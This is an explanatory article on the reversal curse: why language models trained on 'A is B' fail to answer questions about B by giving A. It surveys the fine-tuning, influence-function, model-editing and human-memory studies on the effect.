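# The reversal curse: how the direction of training limits what a language model can answer and check

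## How a left-to-right model learns a fact, and the ways to ask for it back

The sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" describes a fictitious woman and a fictitious film, so a language model can learn about them only if someone puts the sentence into its training text. After training on it and on rewordings that keep the name first, a model can often answer "Who is Daphne Barrington?" But when asked "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?", the same model does no better than picking at random from the names it was trained on.

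*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave its name to a failure of autoregressive language models, which predict each piece of text from the text before it. After training on "A is B", such a model fails to produce A when asked about B. A forward question gives A and asks for B, in the order of the training text, and a reverse question gives B and asks for A. The reversal curse occurs whether the name or the description comes first in training. For example, a model trained on "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" can supply the name when given the description, but fails when given the name. The problem persists in newer models. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented people and found that pure reversals were still hard for it, even after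 they had trained it to reason at length before answering.

The reversal curse matters to anyone who uses a model to check claims. A natural way to test a doubtful statement is to give the model the answer and see whether it recovers what the statement was about. But a model that holds the fact in only one direction may fail this reverse check on true statements as well as false ones, so someone who relies on the result may reject a correct answer. The form of the question matters too, since a model that cannot produce Daphne Barrington's name might still pick it from a list or say yes when someone suggests it.

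### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which the notes for Columbia University's natural language processing course, *COMS 4705*, describe as pieces of words or short chunks of text from a finite vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show how the same procedure can answer questions. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is part of the text, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

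Suppose those two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9. The model's probability for the whole answer is their product, 0.54. The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) derives it from the definition of conditional probability, which is the probability of two things together divided by the probability of the one already known.

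Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to lower a quantity called the loss. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss as an average over the tokens of a text. Each token contributes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to each token that actually came next.

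In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the term for "director" falls when that word becomes more probable after "Daphne Barrington is the". The terms for the film's title fall when its words become more probable after everything that precedes them, including the name. If A is the name and B is the description, training directly raises $p(B \mid A)$. The name can also be a prediction target, but only at the start of the sentence, before any mention of the film. The answer to the reverse question depends on $p(A \mid B)$, the probability of the name after the description, and no term in the sum falls because that probability has risen.

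*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the asymmetry in the same way, with the training sentence reinforcing one conditional probability and the reverse query depending on another. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports experiments consistent with this. Across four reversal benchmarks, training methods succeeded only if they explicitly trained the model to predict the first entity.

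### Two conditionals that need not agree

In probability theory the two conditionals are not independent of each other. Bayes' rule computes one from the other:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\, p(A)}{\sum_{A'} p(B \mid A')\, p(A')}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate $A'$, including A itself. Suppose there are four people, each with probability 0.25 before anyone mentions a film. The probability that "directed *A Journey Through Time*" comes next is 0.97 after Daphne's name and 0.01 after each of the other three. For Daphne, the numerator is 0.97 × 0.25 = 0.2425. The other three people add 3 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0075, so the denominator is 0.25 and the result is 0.2425 / 0.25 = 0.97. Anyone who accepts the forward probabilities should therefore be 97% confident in Daphne once they hear the name of the film.

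A trained model may still assign her a probability of 0.25, as it would with no information. No single probability distribution over people and films is consistent with both the forward probabilities and this reverse one. The model can produce both because it computes each from a different prompt, and no term in the training loss compares them.

For any one string of tokens, an autoregressive model's probabilities multiply correctly by construction. But "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*" and "*A Journey Through Time* was directed by Daphne Barrington" are two different strings, so a model can find the first very likely and the second very unlikely without violating the rules of probability. The two results conflict only because both sentences express the same fact. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a true distribution, the conditionals multiply to the same joint probability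 whether they are calculated in forward, backward or scrambled order. They also point out that a model trained in forward order does not explicitly model the backward conditionals, and that estimating those from it by sampling is computationally infeasible for large bodies of text.

The calculation is easy with four candidates. A programmer could have the model score the film's title after each of the four names, then apply Bayes' rule outside the model. But ordinary questions don't include a list of names. The reasoning model that Chaudhry and colleagues trained did something similar in its chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. It wrote down a name, recalled that person's description in the forward direction, compared it with the description in the question, and tried another name if they differed. This works only if the right name is among the candidates,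 and the model's comparisons were often unreliable.

*CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) measured how far real models depart from Bayes' rule on inputs that weren't designed to make them fail. It computed the joint probability of pairs of neighbouring words twice, once by filling in the first word and then the second, and once in the reverse order. The two results should match under Bayes' rule, but they differed for every model examined. The discrepancies grew with model size for autoregressive models but tended to shrink for masked models, which predict hidden words from the words on both sides.

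Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, got a more encouraging result from a different test. They put a piece of evidence in the prompt, such as a taste for reading social observers, and measured how far it shifted the model's odds between, for example, Jane Austen and William Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author. They then compared that shift with the one Bayes' rule prescribes, given the probabilities the same model assigned to the evidence after each author's name. The correlation between the two shifts ran from about 0.48 in a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 in a Qwen model with nearly 15 billion parameters, the largest they tested, and it rose with size in almost every comparison within a model family. But in the models they tabulate, the observed shift was less than half the prescribed one. Ordinary text presumably discusses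 Austen and her qualities in both orders, so a model could partly follow Bayes' rule in this test and still fail to follow it at all for a fact that its training text gives in only one order.

Methods that rely on a model's forward and reverse conditionals agreeing have to assume that they do. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) proposes scoring an AI agent's possible actions by how well the model can recover the task from each one. Its proof assumes that the two conditionals satisfy Bayes' rule, which the paper calls an idealization.

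### In the weights and in context

A model can get a fact from pretraining, fine-tuning or the prompt. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, trains the model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set, such as questions with good answers or a few thousand sentences about fictional people. Both stages change the weights, so a fact from either is "in the weights", and the model must recall it without seeing it. A fact written in the prompt is "in context". It changes the model's input and the network's temporary internal state but, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, not the weights.

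The reversal curse concerns facts stored in the weights. If the prompt contains the sentence about Daphne Barrington, followed by the question of who directed the film, the model can copy her name from the prompt. Even the models of 2023 did this almost without error. In the formula, the sentence is now to the right of the bar, so the model computes the probability of "Daphne" given a text that already links her to the film.

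Most experiments on the reversal curse fine-tune a model on invented facts, because the experimenter can then control how often each fact appears and in which order its parts are stated. Both are hard to establish for real facts, even with full access to the pretraining text, and nobody outside the companies that build the leading models knows exactly what that text contains. However, brief fine-tuning on synthetic sentences may not resemble the way a model learns facts in pretraining.

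### Producing, choosing and judging

An experimenter can ask for the same fact in three ways. The last column below gives the chance level, which is the score expected from pure guessing.

| Way of asking | Example | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Producing | Who directed *A Journey Through Time*? | 1 in 30, for a guess among thirty names in the test |
| Choosing | Who directed *A Journey Through Time*? (A) Uriah Hawthorne (B) Xavier Pendleton (C) Daphne Barrington (D) Katrina Shelton | 1 in 4 |
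| Judging | Is it true that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*? | 1 in 2, if half of the claims are true |

Only the first of these is fully a reverse question. The other two put the name in the prompt, so a model could in principle start from "Daphne Barrington", recall what it learned about her in the forward direction, and check whether the film matches. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) used this contrast in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* to ask whether the curse is a failure to understand that A and B are the same, or only a failure to recall A from B.

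Models can also be better at judging a fact than producing it when the question isn't reversed. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, including that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Their sample training sentences and their question about the cure both put the disease first, so this is a forward question. The models learned to judge claims about the cure before they could produce its name, and for a time their accuracy was well above chance at judging but near zero at producing. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the difference in people between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. When a model judges a fact correctly but cannot produce it, the direction of training therefore may not be the cause, and the experimenter also needs the model's score on the forward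 question.

When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models produced the new answer, but when asked to judge answers, they still confirmed the old one as well as the new one. A "yes" from such a model is therefore poor evidence that the claim is current.

Older studies found the opposite ordering, with models better at producing answers than at choosing or checking them. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), GPT-4 matched or beat people at writing responses on many tasks but fell behind them at selecting the right response. On a summarisation task, it chose correctly every time when the wrong options were far off the topic and 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, which is a good reason to look at the wrong options before trusting a multiple-choice score. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) describes cases in which a model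 answered a question correctly and then misjudged an answer to it. Many of the tasks in the 2023 paper supplied the relevant text in the prompt, so those results are weak evidence about recall from the weights.

### The measures

Exact-match accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's output contains exactly the expected answer. Berglund and colleagues compute it at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. The measure is strict, especially for descriptions, which can vary in more small ways than names can. For open questions, Lin and colleagues use a more lenient measure, ROUGE-1 recall, which is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's response.

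Both measures depend only on what the model writes. If training had made the right name a thousand times more probable, but still less probable than some other name, exact match would stay at zero. Log-probability can detect such a change. It is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a piece of text. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more likely text. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.97 becomes −0.03, 0.25 becomes −1.39 and 0.01 becomes −4.61. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its successive tokens, because their probabilities multiply.

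A log-probability means little on its own, since it also reflects how common the wording is. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives the example that a model will rate "heart attack" above a rarer expression for the same condition, although both are correct. To correct for this in their reversal experiments, Berglund and colleagues give the model the description and compare its log-probability for the correct name with that for another name from the same training set. If training on "A is B" had taught the model anything about getting from B to A, the correct name should have the higher log-probability on average. In the four-person example, a model that gives each person a probability of 0.25 shows a difference of zero.

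If nine out of ten claims in a yes/no test are true, a model that always answers yes scores 90% without showing any knowledge. Davidson and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the score on true claims and the score on false ones. A model that always answers yes gets 50% on this measure.

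## Invented celebrities and real parents: the experiments that established the effect

Berglund and colleagues made up their facts to be sure that the training text never gave one in the other order. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write pairs of names and descriptions, with each description meant to fit only one person. They then divided the pairs at random into three groups of thirty. The name always came before the description in one group and after it in another. In the third group, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents.

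### Thirty facts in thirty wordings

Each fact came in thirty wordings that kept its parts in the same order, because earlier work had found that rewording a fact helps a model generalise from it. One version of the Daphne Barrington sentence described her as known far and wide for directing a virtual-reality masterpiece. The full set had 3,600 short documents, each about one person. The thirty facts given in both orders were not tested. They were included only because a model might learn from them that such sentences can be reversed, and apply this to the other sixty facts.

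Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on this set and then tested each fact with ten new prompts, some questions and some unfinished sentences. The table gives the exact-match accuracy of the largest version, with 175 billion parameters.

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

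The 50% score is partly due to exact-match scoring, which is stricter on descriptions than on names. The zero beside it is lower than the 3.3% expected from guessing among the thirty names, probably because the same training had taught GPT-3 sixty other names that do come after descriptions, and all of them were wrong answers here.

Training could make the correct name more probable even if accuracy stayed at zero. For the facts that had the name first, Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probabilities of the correct name and a random one, averaged over ten prompts for each description. In three fine-tuning runs of the largest model, the averages were −10.47, −19.49 and −10.87 for the correct name and −10.28, −18.79 and −11.15 for the random name. The difference was not significant on either of two statistical tests in any of the twelve runs, three for each of four model sizes.

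With natural logarithms, −10.47 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 35,000. A model that had narrowed the answer down to the thirty names and then guessed would average −3.4, so these models had not even narrowed it down that far. In eleven of the twelve runs, the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one. But all twelve runs used the same thirty facts, so the runs are not independent, and a small difference in how common the names are could show up in every run.

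The comparison with a random name is necessary because training on a name can make that name more probable everywhere. In an online forum discussion of the paper, one commenter cited an experiment that seemed to contradict it. Someone had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on an invented fact about Tom Cruise, and the model could sometimes give his name when asked about the fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues replied that the training might simply have made "Tom Cruise" a more likely answer to any question. The experiment used only one name, so it could not rule this out.

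Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to remove the effect, and none worked. They varied the learning rate and batch size for the smallest GPT-3 model and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-1, but reverse accuracy stayed near zero at every setting. They also built a larger dataset, with 100 facts per group, 100 wordings of each fact and 40,000 documents in all. After training on this set, the smallest GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% on reversals of either kind.

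Another attempt used prompt tuning, which trains a short series of vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. After prompt tuning on thirty wordings of the Daphne Barrington fact, Llama-1 predicted her name no better from the right description than from somebody else's.

### Instructions in the wrong order

Berglund and colleagues' third experiment used instructions instead of statements about people. Each instruction paired a question with the answer the model should give, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web". One dataset put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). Each dataset had 1,100 instructions, and the training text also included examples of 1,000 of them being followed, with the question and then its answer.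 The test used the other 100 questions.

Llama-1 models of three sizes scored above 80% when the instructions had put the question before the answer, and below 7% when they had put the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case probably don't reflect learning. The answers are related to their questions, so a model that responds to a question about a book with some book title from its training will occasionally be right. The score of one model trained with the answer first kept fluctuating between 0% and 7% during training.

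This result is more telling because the models were given a thousand examples that each matched an instruction with the answer first to a text with the question first. They still could not switch from one order to the other for the remaining hundred.

Berglund and colleagues present the reversal curse as a failure of logical deduction, but they call that description a simplification. Models learn to predict what people would write, which may not be what is true, so a model might deduce "B is A" and still not write it. Nobody can therefore test directly whether a model has made the deduction.

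Their more careful claim is about meta-learning, which here means learning from the whole training text how one kind of sentence relates to another. People often vary the order in which they state a fact, so texts that contain "A is B" are more likely than others to contain "B is A". A good meta-learner would therefore raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B", but the log-probabilities show that GPT-3 did not.

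The researchers acknowledge that they were trying to prove a negative, and that some untried setup might avoid the effect. They used fine-tuning because pretraining a model would have cost too much. One forum commenter considered the reliance on fine-tuning the weak point and predicted that the order would matter less, or not at all, if the same facts appeared in a strong model's pretraining data.

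### Tom Cruise's mother

The second experiment tested facts that models had learned in pretraining. Berglund and colleagues took the thousand most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. It identified the parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. The percentage must be out of 2,000 questions, one about each celebrity's mother and one about the father. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name from each pair and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in 33% of cases. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

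The 33% figure is generous because Berglund and colleagues asked each reverse question ten times, with random sampling, and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up even once. They did this because a parent may have several children, and GPT-4 might correctly name a sibling. Elsewhere in the paper they report a score of 28% for GPT-4, which seems to be the average over single tries. However, their prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it was unsure, and they note that a slightly different prompt might have produced a higher score.

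The choice of pairs is also a problem. The test included a pair only if GPT-4 had already named the parent, so GPT-4's forward score on these pairs is 100% by construction. This kind of selection can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a model can answer half of all questions in each direction, and its success in one direction is independent of its success in the other. If an experimenter keeps only the pairs the model got right in the forward direction, the model will score 100% forwards and about 50% backwards.

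The comparison between 79% and 33% does not have this problem, because the 79% was measured before the selection. The selection probably even raised the reverse score, since the parents GPT-4 can name are likely to appear more often in its training text. A more serious problem is that GPT-4 itself supplied the list of parents. Where it named the wrong person, the expected answer to the reverse question was also wrong, so failing to give that answer would not be evidence about the effect of direction.

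The obscurity of the parents is a more serious problem. Most texts that mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer are about her son, so her name will usually come after his. Berglund and colleagues suspect that this causes the gap, and if so, the experiment shows the reversal curse. But her name is also rare in any position, so a model may have learned little about it. A name can also belong to several people. As one forum commenter pointed out, anyone who hears "Tom Cruise" can assume it means the famous one, but to answer the reverse question they have to work out which Mary Lee Pfeiffer has a famous child. Tom Cruise's mother is a particularly poor example because different sources give her different names, and Berglund and colleagues conceded in the discussion that they should have picked another.

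GPT-4 may also have withheld answers it could have given. OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, and that training could have made it withhold harmless answers about celebrities' parents too. To check this, Berglund and colleagues tested the same pairs on Llama-1 base models, which were pretrained but not further trained in how to behave towards users. All of them were much better at identifying the parent than the child.

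That makes privacy training an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. It also reduces the selection problem, since the pairs depended on what GPT-4 could answer, not Llama-1. But the parents were just as obscure for Llama-1, and Berglund and colleagues did not know exactly what text either model was trained on. They say the experiment does not directly test the reversal curse and call their conclusions from it tentative. For a cleaner test, they suggest using the training texts of GPT-J and BLOOM, two open models for which other researchers have located the mentions of each entity. An experimenter could then look for real facts that occur in only one order.

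Newer models still show this kind of gap, though it seems smaller. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled the answer to 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. Every other model tested except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on the reverse questions. These questions differed from the ones about celebrities' parents, so the numbers do not measure progress since GPT-4.

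Some readers doubted that the effect mattered in practice. One forum commenter argued that if people cared who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, the training text would name her first and then him, and models would learn the fact in that order. Berglund and colleagues agreed for facts that many people care about, but thought this less likely when someone uses a model for scientific research, where an important fact may be new or underrated and appear in only a few places.

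When a reverse question fails, the model may also deny a true fact, which is worse than admitting ignorance. Another commenter had asked ChatGPT what work Ed Witten won a Fields Medal for in 1990, and it replied that he had never won one. When asked who won the medal that year, it included him. This is a single anecdote, but a reverse check in this case would have wrongly rejected a true claim.

### Which training texts make an answer more likely

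Researchers who use invented facts know what the training text contained but can test only fine-tuning, while those who use real facts can test pretraining but don't know what the text contained. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, avoided both problems by estimating how individual passages affect pretrained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters.

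An influence function answers a hypothetical question: if one more passage had been in the training set, how much more or less probable would a particular output be? The direct way to find out is to train the model again with the passage added, which is far too expensive to do for thousands of passages. The influence function estimates the result from the finished model. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $z$ the added passage, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on that passage, and $f$ the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of "George Washington" after a certain prompt. The influence of $z$ on $f$ is

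$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$, with the minus sign in front, gives the change in the weights that would most quickly make the passage more probable. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on the existing training text curves as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would most damage what the model has already learned. $\nabla f(\theta)$ then converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in $f$. A positive result means adding the passage would make the output more probable.

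For a large model, $H$ is too big to compute, and the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it never does in practice. Grosse and colleagues therefore used approximations and considered only some of the network's layers and part of the pretraining text.

One prompt was "The first President of the United States was", with "George Washington" as the completion. The most influential passages nearly always contained both the name and a phrase like "first President of the United States", with the phrase before the name. One, for example, described the passing of power "from the first President of the United States, George Washington", to John Adams. In the larger models, the influential passages varied widely in wording but still put the phrase before the name.

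That result could still reflect how people happen to write about Washington. So Grosse and colleagues made up facts, among them "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much various invented passages would influence the model's prediction of the name. Rewordings had consistently high influence as long as they kept the meaning and put the name last. If a passage left the name out, its influence fell almost to zero.

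When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence was much lower but did not disappear. Grosse and colleagues then deleted everything about the presidency from the reversed sentence, and its influence stayed the same. The remaining influence came from the name becoming more probable in general, not from its link to the office. Berglund and colleagues drew the same distinction by comparing the correct name with a random one. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, gave the same result.

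The effect also appears in translation. For a prompt that asked for a Mandarin translation of an English text, the hundred most influential passages mostly had English followed by its Mandarin translation. When Grosse and colleagues swapped the order of the two languages in those passages, the influence fell by at least a factor of ten, according to their summary. In the example they print in full, it fell by only a factor of four, from 0.116 to 0.030. But the Mandarin text alone had an influence of about 0.020. Subtracting that from both numbers leaves the part that depends on the pairing of the languages, which fell roughly tenfold, from 0.096 to 0.010.

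Grosse and colleagues suggest that the effect arises because a language model's lower layers handle the words it has already read, while its upper layers work out the details of the word to predict. When a training sentence begins with "George Washington", the lower layers process the name as something already read. To answer a question about the first president, the model has to produce the name from the upper layers. The two sets of layers have separate weights, so an update to one does not directly change the other.

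Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation. Training on "A is B" may change how the model represents A so that it includes information about B. Changing the representation of B to include information about A would also make sense, but the update depends only on how well the model predicts B from A, not on whether it will later need to predict A from B.

These results extend the finding to pretrained models, but they depend on approximations. An influence function describes small changes around the final weights, so it could miss effects that occur over a long course of training. Grosse and colleagues say that models might still learn to generalise across word orders in a way their method cannot detect. The fine-tuning experiments measure behaviour directly after training, but in an artificial setting. The two methods agree, which is stronger evidence than either provides alone.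 Other researchers found the same failure at about the same time in models they had trained from scratch.

### Edits that work from one side

A different group of researchers had already run into the problem while working on model editing, which changes a stored fact without retraining, usually by adjusting a small part of the weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an editing method called ROME and noted that its edits are directional. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

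Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured how often edited models can recall a new fact in reverse. They edited models to hold false facts, such as that Paris is the capital of England, and then asked the reverse question, what the capital of England is. A model that had learned the edit in both directions should answer "Paris". In a later version of the work, they used a method called AlphaEdit on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. The edited model gave the new answer to 98.45% of forward questions but only 0.88% of reverse questions. The five other methods that change weights did even worse on the reverse questions.

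This test is harder than the one with invented celebrities. The model had already learned that London is the capital of England, and Xu and colleagues kept only the facts for which it could give the original reverse answer. "Paris" therefore had to compete with "London", whereas the model had no earlier answer to compete with Daphne Barrington's film. But competition alone doesn't explain the result. Xu and colleagues found from the log-probabilities that most of the methods had left the new reverse answer no more probable than before the edit, and some had made it less probable. The probability of the old answer had hardly changed.

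The edited Llama-3 said yes to 30.24% of questions such as whether the capital of England is Paris. Before the edits it had said yes to none, so the edits had some effect on its judgements. However, the score counts only "yes" answers to claims that the edit should have made true, so a model that had just become more likely to say yes in general would also score well.

One-directional editing may be avoidable. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found that training on a dataset of related facts can lead a model to represent them in a bilinear form. Roughly, this means a relation connects two entities through a linear operation on each. In models with this structure, an edit to one fact carried over to its reverse. In models without it, the edit did not carry over.

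The problem also affects diffusion language models, which don't read only from left to right. They fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, so they can, in principle, predict either entity in a fact from the other. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an edit fitted to one side of a fact can still fail to take effect when the question comes from the other side, and proposes an editing method that works on both sides at once.

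### Whether "is" means "equals"

When the linguistics blog Language Log discussed Berglund and colleagues' paper in September 2023, the first commenter thought the models were right not to reverse sentences automatically. The word "is" often puts a thing into a class or gives it a property, as in "Socrates is a man", and such sentences cannot be reversed. A model that reversed every "is" would make many mistakes. Another commenter suggested that the model might not treat "ninth Chancellor of Germany" as identifying one person.

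Some relations have no single reverse answer. Xu and colleagues give the example that Kafka wrote *The Trial*. The question "What did Kafka write?" has several correct answers, so they test relations like this only with yes/no questions. The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's children has a milder version of the same problem.

The sentences about invented celebrities can be reversed without changing their meaning. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" has a definite article, which signals that there is only one composer, so a reader who knows English can tell it apart from "Socrates is a man". One Language Log commenter added that a system able to reason should tell them apart too, and that a model that always reversed "is" would be just as bad as one that never did. Invented descriptions also avoid the ambiguities of real ones. Olaf Scholz is the ninth Chancellor of Germany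 only if the count begins in 1949. Berglund and colleagues first used him as their opening example, then replaced him with Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman in space.

The log-probabilities provide a stronger reply. Even when it is uncertain whether a sentence can be reversed, the sentence is some evidence for the reverse, so a model trained on it should give the correct name at least a little more probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues made this point in the forum discussion and noted that they had found no increase at all. They added that even a relation with no exact reverse is evidence that two things are connected. For example, someone who learns that A is the mother of B can expect B to know A.

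The same failure occurs without any statement of identity, as in the instructions that put the answer first and in the Mandarin translations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested the objection directly by training models on facts from a knowledge graph, a collection of entities and the relations between them. This design let the order of the facts vary separately from the models' grasp of inverse relations. The failures came from the order, not from a failure to understand inverse relations. When the training data included both orders, the models answered forward and reverse questions with nearly the same accuracy.

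One forum commenter defended a narrower version of the objection, arguing that people reverse the sentence about the composer by using their knowledge of the world rather than a general rule about "is". They know what composers are, how people name pieces of music, and that a piece usually has one composer. On this view, a model that fails to reverse the sentence lacks such detailed knowledge, and its logic is not at fault. This may well be how people do it, and it is a fair criticism of the phrase "logical deduction". But it is a less convincing explanation of the results, because GPT-3 had been trained on text about many composers and directors before the experiment, and it could reverse the same sentences almost perfectly when they were in the prompt.

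### Whether people do any better

Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. Berglund and colleagues mention this, along with psychological studies in which people found it harder to recall lists in reverse order. If human memory also depends on direction, the reversal curse might be an ordinary feature of learning rather than a defect specific to language models.

The alphabet and a poem are long sequences, but a fact such as who directed a film links only two things. In the closest laboratory equivalent, people study pairs of words and then try to recall either word from the other. The great majority of these studies found no difference between the two directions, though some did. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no result in people as stark as the complete failure they found in models.

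In *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*, van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues (2025) showed people and macaque monkeys pairs of a picture and a spoken label, always in the same order, over three days. They then scanned their brains while presenting some items with the wrong partner. In the 31 people, the wrong partner produced a response typical of surprise whether the pair came in the learned order or the reverse, but in the monkeys it did so only in the learned order. The first experiment had just two monkeys, but the result agrees with four decades of behavioural studies in which animals struggled to reverse what they had learned.

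The psychologists Chartier and Fagot reviewed 37 human studies and found that nearly all of them might have taught both directions by accident, for instance by showing the two items on the screen together. Navarro and Wasserman (2025) designed an experiment without these flaws in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*.

Participants learned which symbol to choose after seeing a certain object, and which object to choose after seeing a certain symbol. The pairings were arranged so that reversing them led to mistakes. For example, a person might learn to choose symbol 5 after object 5, but the right choice after symbol 5 was object 8. Anyone who reversed the first pairing would be tempted to pick object 5, and would do worse on trials that offered it than on trials that did not. Participants showed clear signs of reversing the pairings, even when the first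 item had been off the screen for a full second before the choices appeared.

In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), Han and McClelland gave people and language models the same facts to learn. The facts ranked five historical figures by their supposed skill at chess, and each was a true-or-false statement, such as that Einstein is better than Lincoln. Statements about any two neighbours in the ranking always named the same person first. Of the 72 human participants, 54 learned the statements well enough to go on to the test. Three fine-tuned models with 67 to 70 billion parameters learned all the statements perfectly.

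The models fell to chance on test statements that gave the two names in the other order. People remained accurate on every type of question, averaging about 90% overall when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley and 86% when it put him below. The questions were true/false and always included both names, so the models failed even though they didn't have to produce a name. The result compares people only with fine-tuned models, because people can't undergo pretraining.

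Many of the people in this experiment said afterwards that they had combined the statements into a single ranking, which nobody had told them to do, and consulted it during the test. They answered almost everything correctly. Others had memorised the statements one by one, and they were less accurate overall and took longer over the reversed ones.

This fits a guess that Berglund and colleagues made in the forum discussion, and called highly speculative, that people may also learn in one direction but make up for it by rehearsing a new fact in both orders. Someone learning Spanish, for example, might repeat "casa, house, casa, house". Human memory would then be more like a language model's than it appears, and the difference would lie in how people rehearse what they are learning. But the subjects in the brain-imaging study reversed the pairs even though their only task was to watch and listen,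 so if rehearsal is the explanation, people must do it without being prompted.

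## Synthetic biographies: reverse lookup and yes/no questions

Berglund and colleagues could control a model's training data only during fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this limit by pretraining small models from scratch on text they had generated. In 2024 they extended the study with larger models and more data.

The reverse-lookup study, Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, uses biographies of 100,000 invented people created for a companion study, Part 3.1 (2023). A program gave each person a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. It then wrote one sentence per attribute, choosing the wording from about fifty templates. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked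 for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

A model trained only on these biographies has no other source of information about Anya. If all of her biographies begin with her name, the experimenter knows that the model has never seen her birth date before her name. The model also cannot infer one attribute from another, because the program drew them independently. The only exception is the employer's city, which follows from the employer.

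Allen-Zhu and Li trained the model on everyone's biographies, but on questions and answers about only half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. Before the test, the model might have been trained on reverse questions about 50,000 people, so a failure is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the question. They tried two schedules, one with all the biographies before any questions and the other with biographies and questions mixed from the start.

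Even on forward questions, a model answered only 9.7% correctly when each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order and the model was given the questions after the biographies. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, it answered more than 96% correctly. In a single fixed text, a model can predict Anya's employer from everything that comes before it, including her university and major, without linking the employer to her name alone. Rewording and shuffling tie each attribute more closely to the name.

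### Finding a person from their attributes

The reverse questions came in ten versions. The hardest gave only a birth date, which is not always enough to identify someone, because the program had only 67,200 possible dates for 100,000 people. A birth date and birth city together nearly always identify one person. The easiest version gave every attribute and asked only for the person's first name, which was one of 400.

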